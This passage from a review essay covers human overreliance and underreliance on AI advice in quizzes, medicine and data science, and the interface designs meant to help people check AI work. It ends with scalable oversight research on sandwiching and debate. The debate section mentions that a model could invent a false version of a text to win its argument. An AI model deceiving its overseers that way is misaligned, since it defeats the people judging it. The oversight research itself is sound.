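| 1b: people could see one of its recorded answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with a reminder at every question | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appeared automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
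| 4: advice appeared automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people got 27.5 per cent of the questions right without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. The AI's advice therefore replaced some right answers, as well as supplying answers people didn't have. The second experiment also measured confidence, which rose from an average of 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it.

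This misplaced confidence can cost people money. Participants gained as much for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than even chance of being right. People with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5, which made answering seem worthwhile, but they got 17 per cent of the questions right and 81 per cent wrong. They lost an average of about 38 cents over six questions, while people without AI lost about 8 cents.

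Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants were not relying sensibly on a good tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. People whose own chatbot is usually right have some reason to expect the same of another one.

The experiments show that a wrong answer from an AI can displace both "I don't know" and a right answer. Because of the questions chosen, they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, where models are right much more often. Even on these questions, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right on every question except the hardest. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right, and in that case the change would often be an improvement. The experiments also reveal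 little about experts, since few people have special knowledge of subjects such as the turtle in *Momo*.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Physicians judging medical cases do have relevant knowledge. Medical researchers often call overreliance on a machine's advice automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and all of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

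Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the others, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Every participant had the training and could see AI advice, so these results don't show how much the training helped or whether wrong advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which wrong advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without help.

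Two studies of breast imaging compare readers with different amounts of experience. In the first, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the second, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) 15 invented cases, each with a written description of the images and an AI estimate of the cancer risk. About half of the estimates were wrong.

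| Readers | Errors with right advice | Errors with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms: inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Rating mammograms: moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Rating mammograms: very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% |
| Choosing the next step for a patient: early-stage residents | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Choosing the next step for a patient: advanced residents | 9.3% | 10.7% |

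Experience helped in both studies, but wrong advice barely affected the advanced residents, while it did affect radiologists with far more experience. Differences in the tasks may explain this. The radiologists had to find and judge abnormalities in an image, whereas the residents read descriptions that already named them. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The wrong estimates shown to residents differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points, so anyone who understood the description had a good chance of noticing the conflict. Advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among early-stage residents.

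The early-stage residents' mistakes could have been serious for real patients. In cancer cases, they chose the right next step 48 per cent of the time when the AI estimate was wrong, compared with 92 per cent when it was right. The study had only ten residents at each level, and two radiologists decided what counted as the right answer.

Comparing right advice with wrong advice also mixes the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice, which may help beginners do better than they could alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem by having nine readers assess the same brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent. It fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately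 experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers. Each figure is based on only 30 readings.

Physicians also accepted wrong advice before language models became common. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often see such images but have less training in reading them. Each person received wrong advice on two of the eight X-rays.

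| With wrong advice on two X-rays | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Got both wrong | 28% | 42% |
| Got one wrong | 44% | 41% |
| Got neither wrong | 28% | 17% |

These shares imply that radiologists misdiagnosed about 50 per cent of the X-rays that came with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 62 per cent. The differences within each group were larger than the difference between the groups. As many radiologists misdiagnosed both of these X-rays as misdiagnosed neither, and nothing Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would be misled. A hospital therefore could not assume that a particular radiologist would catch an error just because radiologists do better on average.

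### Experts who reject right advice

Someone who rejected all advice from an AI system would never accept its errors but would also lose everything it got right. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied both mistakes: accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. Twenty-two doctors looked for early cancer in videos of the gullet, with and without an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas. Their counts give the doctors' relative AI reliance (first row) and relative self-reliance (second row).

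| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alone, AI right: switched to the right diagnosis | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Right alone, AI wrong: kept the right diagnosis | 37 of 52 (71%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |

The experts resisted wrong advice about as well as the non-experts did, but they made less use of right advice. There were only four experts, so one or two people who rarely took advice could have produced the difference. Still, underreliance was the bigger problem among all the doctors. In 165 of 1,034 decisions, they gave a wrong diagnosis even though the AI was right, while wrong advice turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one in 20.

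By Roser and colleagues' counts, accepting every AI diagnosis would have raised doctors' accuracy from 74 to 85 per cent, a gain of about 11 points. They suggest a gain of about 16 per cent, but that overlooks 55 decisions that doctors got right when the AI was wrong. In interviews, doctors often could not say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found similar reluctance among senior doctors. When the AI's diagnosis differed from their first one, professors accepted its recommendation 66 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for senior residents and 80 per cent for junior residents. When professors rejected the recommendation, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases. Across all three groups, doctors who accepted it were right 96 per cent of the time.

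Whether disagreeing with an AI leads to more mistakes depends on how good the AI is at the task. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists examined X-rays of children with brittle bones. Most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of them. The AI's errors in those instances were mostly missed fractures.

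Suppose the accountant labels 80 per cent of payment pairs correctly on her own, the system labels 90 per cent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 pairs, they will disagree on about 26. The system will be right on about 18 of those (0.9 × 0.2 × 100), and she will be right on about 8 (0.8 × 0.1 × 100). If she always overrules the system, she will get about ten fewer labels right than if she always follows it. She therefore needs a better reason to reject its answer than a vague feeling that it is wrong, such as knowing that invoices 77 and 77-A are the same bill, a fact the averages don't take into account.

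Physicians may also gain little from a good model because they do not get good answers from it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. The physicians who had the model may have discounted its correct advice, or told it less than the researchers did, as members of the public did in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

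Specialists may have less to gain from AI help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists.

### How well people judge their own work

How carefully people check depends partly on how confident they are. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, 319 knowledge workers described tasks they had used generative AI for. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. An accountant who is sure of both her own knowledge and the system therefore has reason both to check its answer closely and to accept it. The survey relied on self-reports, and self-confidence is not the same as expertise. In the gullet study, experts were more confident than non-experts whether or not they were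 right.

Experience using AI does not seem to make people better judges of their own results. Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population that worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their performance less accurately.

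Professionals can also be wrong about how much AI helps them. In the trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 16 developers worked on real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. It slowed them down, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them almost as much time as they had expected. Their knowledge of the code did not help them notice the delay, perhaps because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI.

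In February 2026, METR reported that newer data pointed towards a speed-up, but it considered the estimate unreliable, partly because many developers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed is more lasting, because better tools do not by themselves improve people's sense of time.

Experts' claims to be cautious also need checking against what they do. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, none of 23 specialists in brain imaging and only two of 42 other radiologists said they trusted AI output that conflicted with their own reading. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI rather than a human, but it influenced their diagnoses just as much.

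### When knowledge of the subject helps

Domain expertise protects people best when the error concerns something they know and they examine that part of the result. The false aneurysms matched experienced readers' knowledge well because they included unusual but normal artery shapes, which someone who has read many scans has probably seen before. The circular label in the 20-professional study was a worse match, and most of the data-science experts who built a model missed it.

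A deadline can prevent experts from using what they know, although it does not necessarily make people more trusting. In the second experiment by Shaw and Nave, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They followed wrong advice 72 per cent of the time, about as often as people without a limit (75 per cent). But among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on questions with wrong advice was 12 per cent with the limit and 20 per cent without it. The limit seems to have left them less able to find the right answer themselves. But more time is not enough on its own. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the errors still lowered their scores.

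Experts who delegate a whole task lose another safeguard, because they have not formed their own view of the case to compare with the answer. In the study of 20 professionals, the expert who left the work to several agents could not explain the result. People are also more likely to defer to an answer the harder it is to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

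Polished output can make a wrong answer more persuasive even to specialists, but the effect depends on the output's format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 real cases to 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, in one of three formats.

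| Format of GPT-4's output | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 63–80% for the first on the list |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

Radiologists repeated the model's wrong diagnosis most often when it came first in a list of alternatives, although such a list might be expected to encourage doubt. They were no more likely to repeat a mistake when the model gave detailed reasoning than when it gave only a diagnosis. The model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, and not on the same ones in every format, so some of the difference may come from the cases themselves.

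## Which interface designs help people check, and for whom?

Showing people why an AI system gave an answer doesn't always help them catch its mistakes. Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning repeated its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests why explanations often fail. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and many explanations take about as much effort to check as the task takes to do. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking clearly easier than doing the task.

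### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes. In their first experiment, 340 online participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people got right alone in pilot tests. Half the participants saw only the suggestion. The others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

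In small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people with the path accepted fewer. Following the path saves little work in a small maze, which is easy to solve anyway, but it saves a lot in a large one. In later experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow. It also fell when a right answer earned more money, which fits the effect of payment and feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

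The mazes required no specialist knowledge, so the experiments can't show whether experts or novices gain more. Mistakes in the mazes, such as a path through a wall, were also unusually easy to see. A language model's explanation for a wrong answer can be plausible and contain no error that obvious.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from 29 comparisons in earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and people and AI together did better than either alone every time. In the other 24, it did not, and people and AI did better together in only three. In those three, they also did better together when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. Fok classified the explanations after the studies' results were published, which may have made the pattern look neater than it is.

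The same kind of explanation can help people check one answer but not another. If an AI system gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that states this, the reader can verify the answer at once. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader may miss the last line, which calls the film terrible. These highlights show only what influenced the answer, so the reader can't tell from them whether it is right.

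An explanation may also let people check for only one kind of mistake. If the accountant sees both payments beside each invoice on her list, she can quickly spot a false alarm, but the display won't help her find duplicates the system left out.

A simple calculation shows when a check is worthwhile:

error rate × chance that the check catches an error × cost of an error > cost of the check

Suppose the system labels pairs of payments and gets 5 per cent wrong, and the accountant's department loses 60 minutes to each wrong label. These numbers and the ones below are invented.

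| Who checks, and how | Minutes per check | Errors caught | Expected saving per label | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant, using the bank statement | 2 | 80% | 0.05 × 0.80 × 60 = 2.4 minutes | +0.4 |
| The accountant, with both payments side by side | 0.5 | 80% | 2.4 minutes | +1.9 |
| The accountant, reading a paragraph of the system's reasoning | 1 | 10% | 0.05 × 0.10 × 60 = 0.3 minutes | −0.7 |
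| A colleague who doesn't know the suppliers, with both payments side by side | 0.5 | 10% | 0.3 minutes | −0.2 |

The side-by-side display makes checking faster, but only someone who knows the suppliers benefits. If the system improved and got only 1 per cent of labels wrong, even the accountant's quick check would take slightly more time than it saved (0.5 minutes spent to save 0.48). Checking every label would then be worthwhile only if each mistake wasted more time. The calculation leaves out the chance that she would reject a correct label.

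Fok gives an example that shows who could gain most from explanations that are easy to verify. In it, an AI system is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let people recognise every right answer. Someone who alone would be right 80 per cent of the time rises to 82 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and someone who would be right half the time rises to 55 per cent. The weaker person gains more because the example assumes that both can verify the answers equally well. Fok also points out that, in practice, people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a correct solution.

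People also need the power to act on what they find. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who worked with AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. Two bank branch managers described loan decisions that ignored the reason for a bankruptcy, such as medical bills or a natural disaster. The managers could recognise the omission but had few ways to record it or change the decision. A better explanation might have helped them advise the customer, but it would not have corrected the decision.

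### Committing to an answer before seeing the advice

An interface can make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own answer first or by making them wait for the system's explanation. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing.

Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs with questions about food. The designs reduced overreliance, but people also followed correct advice less often. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose an interface by user ratings might reject the one that worked best. The experiment predates today's language models, and its task differs greatly from professional work.

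Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may help experts, because they form a judgment before the advice can influence it. Novices may only record a guess, which gives them little to compare with the advice. Committing first may also make people stubborn. In the study of middle-ear diseases, doctors made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and when professors rejected the AI's recommendation, they were wrong more often than right. No professors saw the recommendation first, so the study can't show whether committing to a diagnosis made professors more reluctant to change it.

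This design also loses much of the time AI could save. The accountant can label ten payment pairs before seeing the system's labels to help her judge its work, but if she had to label the whole year's pairs first, she would hardly need the system.

Fok describes an alternative in which the system gives evidence for and against several options without recommending one. People must decide for themselves, but they don't have to gather all the evidence. Unlike the ranked list of diagnoses that Spitzer and colleagues tested, this design puts no answer first. For an invoice that might be a duplicate, the system could show the accountant the matching supplier and amount as evidence for duplication, and the different invoice numbers as evidence against it.

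### Showing where the answer is doubtful

A system can show how uncertain it is with a percentage, a phrase such as "I'm not sure", or a mark on a doubtful passage. These signals can help people focus their checking on the answers most likely to be wrong, though they don't make each check easier.

Suppose five of the accountant's 100 labels are wrong. As before, a check against the bank statement takes two minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each error wastes an hour.

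| What she checks | Wrong labels among them | Time spent | Time saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 labels | 5 | 200 minutes | 240 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Ten labels that the system marks as doubtful, if the marks are informative | 4 | 20 minutes | 192 minutes | 172 minutes |
| Ten marked labels, if the marks are random | 0.5 on average | 20 minutes | 24 minutes | 4 minutes |

Good marks make her time more than four times as valuable, but they leave one wrong label unmarked, and she may now assume it is right. Random marks are worse than they look in the table, because they could lead her to assume the same about four or five wrong labels.

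A percentage also gives an expert little to reason with. In interviews by Lee and colleagues, several participants wanted to see alternatives as well as the top recommendation. A radiologist wanted the system to show why it might be wrong, for example because the slices of a brain scan were too thick or the images differed from its training data. A specialist can judge whether thick slices would hide the kind of bleeding they are looking for, but a patient without that expertise might benefit more from advice to see a doctor.

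These interviews show what experts want, but not whether it would help them catch more errors. Experiments would also have to test whether the warnings are reliable, since a system can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

### Editing the steps and assumptions

When an analysis takes many steps, people may find it easier to check the plan than the result. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by Kazemitabaar and colleagues that lets users change the code for a data analysis by editing its steps and assumptions. Another system, WaitGPT, draws the code as a diagram of operations. Users can inspect the data between operations and change an operation directly.

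Correcting an assumption can save a lot of work because one wrong assumption may affect many results. If the accountant corrects the rule for matching invoices, she fixes 77 and 77-A and every similar case at once, and she doesn't need to know how to program. When a user can state a rule exactly, a machine can do the checking, as FlowCheck does for web applications.

The benefits are less certain in practice. In the earlier experiment with 24 spreadsheet users, editable steps helped people keep partly right answers but did not reduce the number of attempts they needed. A list of assumptions helps only if it includes the one that is wrong. The accountant can't correct a rule about instalments that the system applies without listing.

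Chen and colleagues' system flagged suspicious steps in agents' data-science work, and 56 per cent of its warnings concerned unverified assumptions about how the data were organised. The agents' mistakes seldom crashed the program. More often, the agents produced results that looked complete but rested on a questionable assumption or unsuitable processing. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents should ask before an important step, such as deleting records, and explain which data it would affect. Without that explanation, the user may not know enough to decide.

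### Summarising an agent's work

An agent may produce thousands of lines of code, messages and error reports while it works. MUSE, the system that Chen and colleagues built, divides this log into stages, such as cleaning the data or training a model, and describes each at five levels of detail:

1. The title of the stage.
2. A summary in ordinary language.
3. A list of the smaller steps.
4. Details such as the files the agent created and the settings it chose.
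5. The original code, commands and output.

Users move between levels with a slider. MUSE also checks each stage and attaches a warning if something looks wrong. Users can ask about the warning, choose one of several suggested repairs, or ask MUSE to write and run a test.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a sales manager who wants to forecast demand. He sees a warning that the agent deleted every row with a missing value, including early sales records that might still be useful. He doesn't fully understand the code, but he can choose "Keep rows with partial history". Later, he asks MUSE to recalculate the forecast's accuracy score, and the result matches. This check rules out an arithmetic error, but it would not reveal that the score measures the wrong thing. For example, it would not catch the circular label that fooled most of the model-builders in the 20-professional study.

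To test the design, they gave 15 people two data-science tasks each, such as predicting how long food deliveries take, and allowed 30 minutes per task. Five people saw the agent's raw log. Five saw layered summaries modelled on an earlier system called DiLLS, with warnings but no tools for acting on them. Five used MUSE. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, both fairly recent but no longer the newest models.

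Chen and colleagues counted participants as experts if they had more than five years of computer science training or had experience developing agents. Six participants were experts and the other nine were novices. The table groups each participant's published results by expertise.

| | Raw log | DiLLS-style summaries | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that experts completed correctly | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
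| Tasks that novices completed correctly | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Experts' average time | 23.0 minutes | 17.0 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
| Novices' average time | 28.3 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 18.7 minutes |
| Average confidence in the result, both groups | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that prior programming or agent-development experience did not significantly affect people's ability to complete the tasks, but they ran statistical tests only on how long people took and how often they restarted. Experts completed all 12 of their tasks, while novices completed 11 of 18. This gap is uncertain because two novices who used the raw log accounted for four of the seven failures. Still, the pattern suggests that better summaries help novices finish the tasks and help experts finish them faster.

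The results are weaker evidence about how well people catch mistakes. All seven failures lasted the full 30 minutes, so people probably failed mostly because they ran out of time. The comparison with the raw log also can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the warnings, since people with the raw log had neither. People were significantly faster with MUSE than with the raw log, but not significantly faster than with the DiLLS-style summaries.

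MUSE's clearest advantage over those summaries was in repairs. People resolved an average of 2.8 warnings with MUSE and 0.8 with the summaries, although both groups received about the same number of warnings. MUSE let people choose a repair beside the warning, while those using the summaries often had to open another program to find and fix the problem.

People asked for seven revisions after warnings about method, such as testing a model on only one split of the data. Warnings about the meaning or organisation of the data led to two revisions and one question. Chen and colleagues think people acted on warnings that had an obvious fix and left alone those that required deeper knowledge of the subject. If so, marking a doubtful step is not enough for someone who can't judge it. The accountant might ignore a warning about how to test a model but know immediately whether two columns refer to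 the same supplier.

Confidence was also a poor predictor of success. People with the DiLLS-style summaries were the least confident, yet they completed as many tasks as those with MUSE. People using MUSE reported much more trust in the results, but they used its verification button only five times in ten tasks. Their higher trust may have come more from the interface feeling reassuring than from checking the results.

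Chen and colleagues also sorted participants by how they worked. Three delegators mostly trusted the agent, eight collaborators checked selectively, and four auditors examined its work closely. These habits did not simply follow expertise, since two of the three delegators were experts, as were two of the four auditors. One expert said, "I am very confident that AI can do everything right." An interface that gave every expert less help with checking would therefore suit some of them badly.

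### Matching the explanation to the user

People with different expertise may need different explanations of the same answer. In interviews by Lee and colleagues, experienced clinicians wanted brief signals that could confirm or challenge their judgment, while less experienced workers needed fuller reasoning to learn from. Lee and colleagues conclude that a single explanation could slow experts down and still tell trainees too little. The radiologist who raised this problem sketched separate designs for the two groups. An acute care physician recalled that during her training, the tools had been too opaque to learn from.

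This evidence comes from a few people's accounts of clinical decision aids, and nobody measured how long these people took or how many errors they caught. A system could adapt its explanations to the user, but it would first need information about what the user knows.

*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant for a business software platform. The assistant gave novices more detail and step-by-step directions, and experts shorter answers with more technical terms. The analysis covered 13 people who answered certification questions with GPT-4o's help, once with adapted answers and once with standard ones. The system took each person's expertise from their role and experience instead of guessing it.

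| Score on questions where people used the assistant | Standard answers | Adapted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five novices | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Four intermediate users | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Four experts | 68.3% | 74.2% |

The groups are too small to draw firm conclusions from these differences. People also found the adapted version more mentally demanding and frustrating, perhaps because novices had longer answers to read and only ten minutes for eight questions. When four of the novices later compared answers without a time limit, they preferred the adapted ones in about 80 per cent of comparisons, suggesting that a detailed explanation can be easier to understand but take too long to use when time is short.

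The experiment also showed that a system could easily misjudge people's expertise from how they write. During the exam, novices wrote longer questions with more technical terms than experts did. Li and colleagues had expected the opposite, which was the pattern in everyday use of the platform.

| Who wrote the questions | Average length in words | Technical terms per question |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate users, everyday work | 9.7 | 0.10 |
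| Experts, everyday work | 11.0 | 0.19 |
| Novices, exam | 20.1 | 1.97 |
| Intermediate users, exam | 9.3 | 1.60 |
| Experts, exam | 10.8 | 1.22 |

Novices often copied the wording of the exam, although the instructions told them not to. A language model that rated users' expertise from their questions also rated the novices highest. A system that judged expertise this way could have given novices short, technical answers, which they were the least able to check. The same could happen when an accountant pastes in an error message full of programming terms.

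*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) describes a system that estimates someone's expertise from what they write and how they type it, including pauses and corrections. Experts tend to type the technical terms of their subject faster and more evenly. Forty students wrote 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise for each on a five-point scale. The system's estimates differed from these ratings by 0.40 points on average, compared with 1.16 for the best earlier method.

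That comparison makes the typing data look more useful than they were. Without them, the average error was still only 0.49, so most of the improvement did not depend on typing. The earlier method was also a weak baseline. Students called themselves novices for 651 of the questions, and always answering "novice" would have given an average error of about 0.95 across the whole set. The best results also required ten earlier questions labelled by the same person. Estimates were less accurate with examples from other people, which are all the system would have for a new user.

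In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated answers from GPT-5.3, a 2026 model. Answers adapted to the system's estimate scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for answers adapted to the students' own ratings and 3.59 for unadapted answers. Satisfaction rose at every level of expertise, though least for intermediate users. Park and colleagues measured only satisfaction in the follow-up, so the students may have liked the answers more without getting better at finding mistakes in them.

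A system can also ask what the user knows. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, gave GPT-4o the same questions several times. Its guesses about the user's expertise were often inconsistent, or it declined to guess. Their system, PASSING, therefore asks an average of 1.2 questions about the user's knowledge before it answers.

In tests with people, PASSING identified the correct level of expertise out of five between 56 and 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. An earlier method managed 16 to 20 per cent, about what random guessing would achieve. But the participants were playing roles, since Cao and Huang assigned each person a level of expertise and a list of what someone at that level would know. Real novices may not recognise the gaps in their knowledge, and some may claim to know more than they do. The newer of the two models was DeepSeek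 V4-Pro, so an outdated model does not explain all the remaining mistakes.

Letting users choose how answers are presented may be simpler than having the system guess who is using it. Li and colleagues recommend giving people control over features such as the length of an answer, since the same person may want a short one before a deadline and a longer one afterwards. With the slider in MUSE, a sales manager can stay with the plain-language summary and a programmer can open the code.

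## Can people check work that is beyond their own ability?

Reading the code helps only someone who can judge what it does. The accountant cannot judge the program behind her list, and a programmer might be just as unable to check a proof in number theory. With a capable enough model, every user is in the novice's position on some tasks. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of how people can supervise a system that has more knowledge or ability than they do.

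The problem is hard to study because researchers can't tell whether a method of checking works if nobody knows whether the answers are right.

### Testing novices where experts know the answer

In 2021, Cotra proposed a way around this difficulty, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts direct the model and decide when its work is good enough, without help from experts or from anything experts have written. Experts then grade the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They are as unsure of the model's work as experts might be of a future system's, but in this case experts can find their mistakes.

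Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could use the model only through chat, and the researchers used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of expert graders. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about stories of some 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question.

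| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, using the best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The model's help closed a little over half of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions (18 of 33 points) and almost two thirds on the story questions (28 of 45). Participants found ways to test the model without knowing the answer. They asked for separate facts before asking the whole question, turned each answer choice into a true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

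These are early results from a 2022 model and four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group for doing far better alone than the others. They also revealed the right answer after every question, so participants could learn which tactics worked. Real supervisors rarely get that help. Even so, participants sometimes accepted confident false claims. Their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54 to 80 per cent, slightly more than their accuracy justified.

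Later work has kept the design but made the conditions harder. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers with an AI system they know is usually, but not always, right. It concludes that giving them useful help is difficult. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who want software but cannot fully specify it or check the result. It evaluates the written requirements the model produces for them rather than the software, because reviewing a large program takes expertise and makes it hard to tell coding faults from misunderstandings of what the user wanted.

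### Judging a debate between two models

Someone who cannot check an answer may still be able to judge an argument about it. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that each side would expose the other's mistakes.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read but the judges could not. Each model argued for one of two answers over three rounds and could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

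The 21 judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 60 per cent with only the question and the two answers. In earlier research, people who had the text scored 89 per cent on questions of this kind. Letting judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Judges were more often right when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues kept only judgments made with at least 75 per cent confidence, 65 per cent of the questions remained, and judges had got 94 per cent of those right.

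But these judges were at a disadvantage only because they couldn't read the story. Khan and colleagues point out that future models may also reason better than their judges. They add that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. Its 507 participants chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to misjudge a claim about American policy on them in the 1970s.

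| Correct choices by human judges | Before, or without help | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: debate | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: consultancy | 60% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues: consultancy | 51% | 49% |

Debate helped again, but people scored only eight points higher than expected from guessing. The percentages fit groups of about 90 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. Confidence was also a weaker guide, with a quarter of judgments wrong even when people were at least 85 per cent confident. The verified quotations probably explain much of the difference between the two studies, because Khan and colleagues' judges could trust them whichever side presented them.

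Combining several people's judgments helped somewhat more. In Carro and colleagues' study, groups using a weighted vote went from 46 per cent correct before the debate to 65 per cent after it. Further discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

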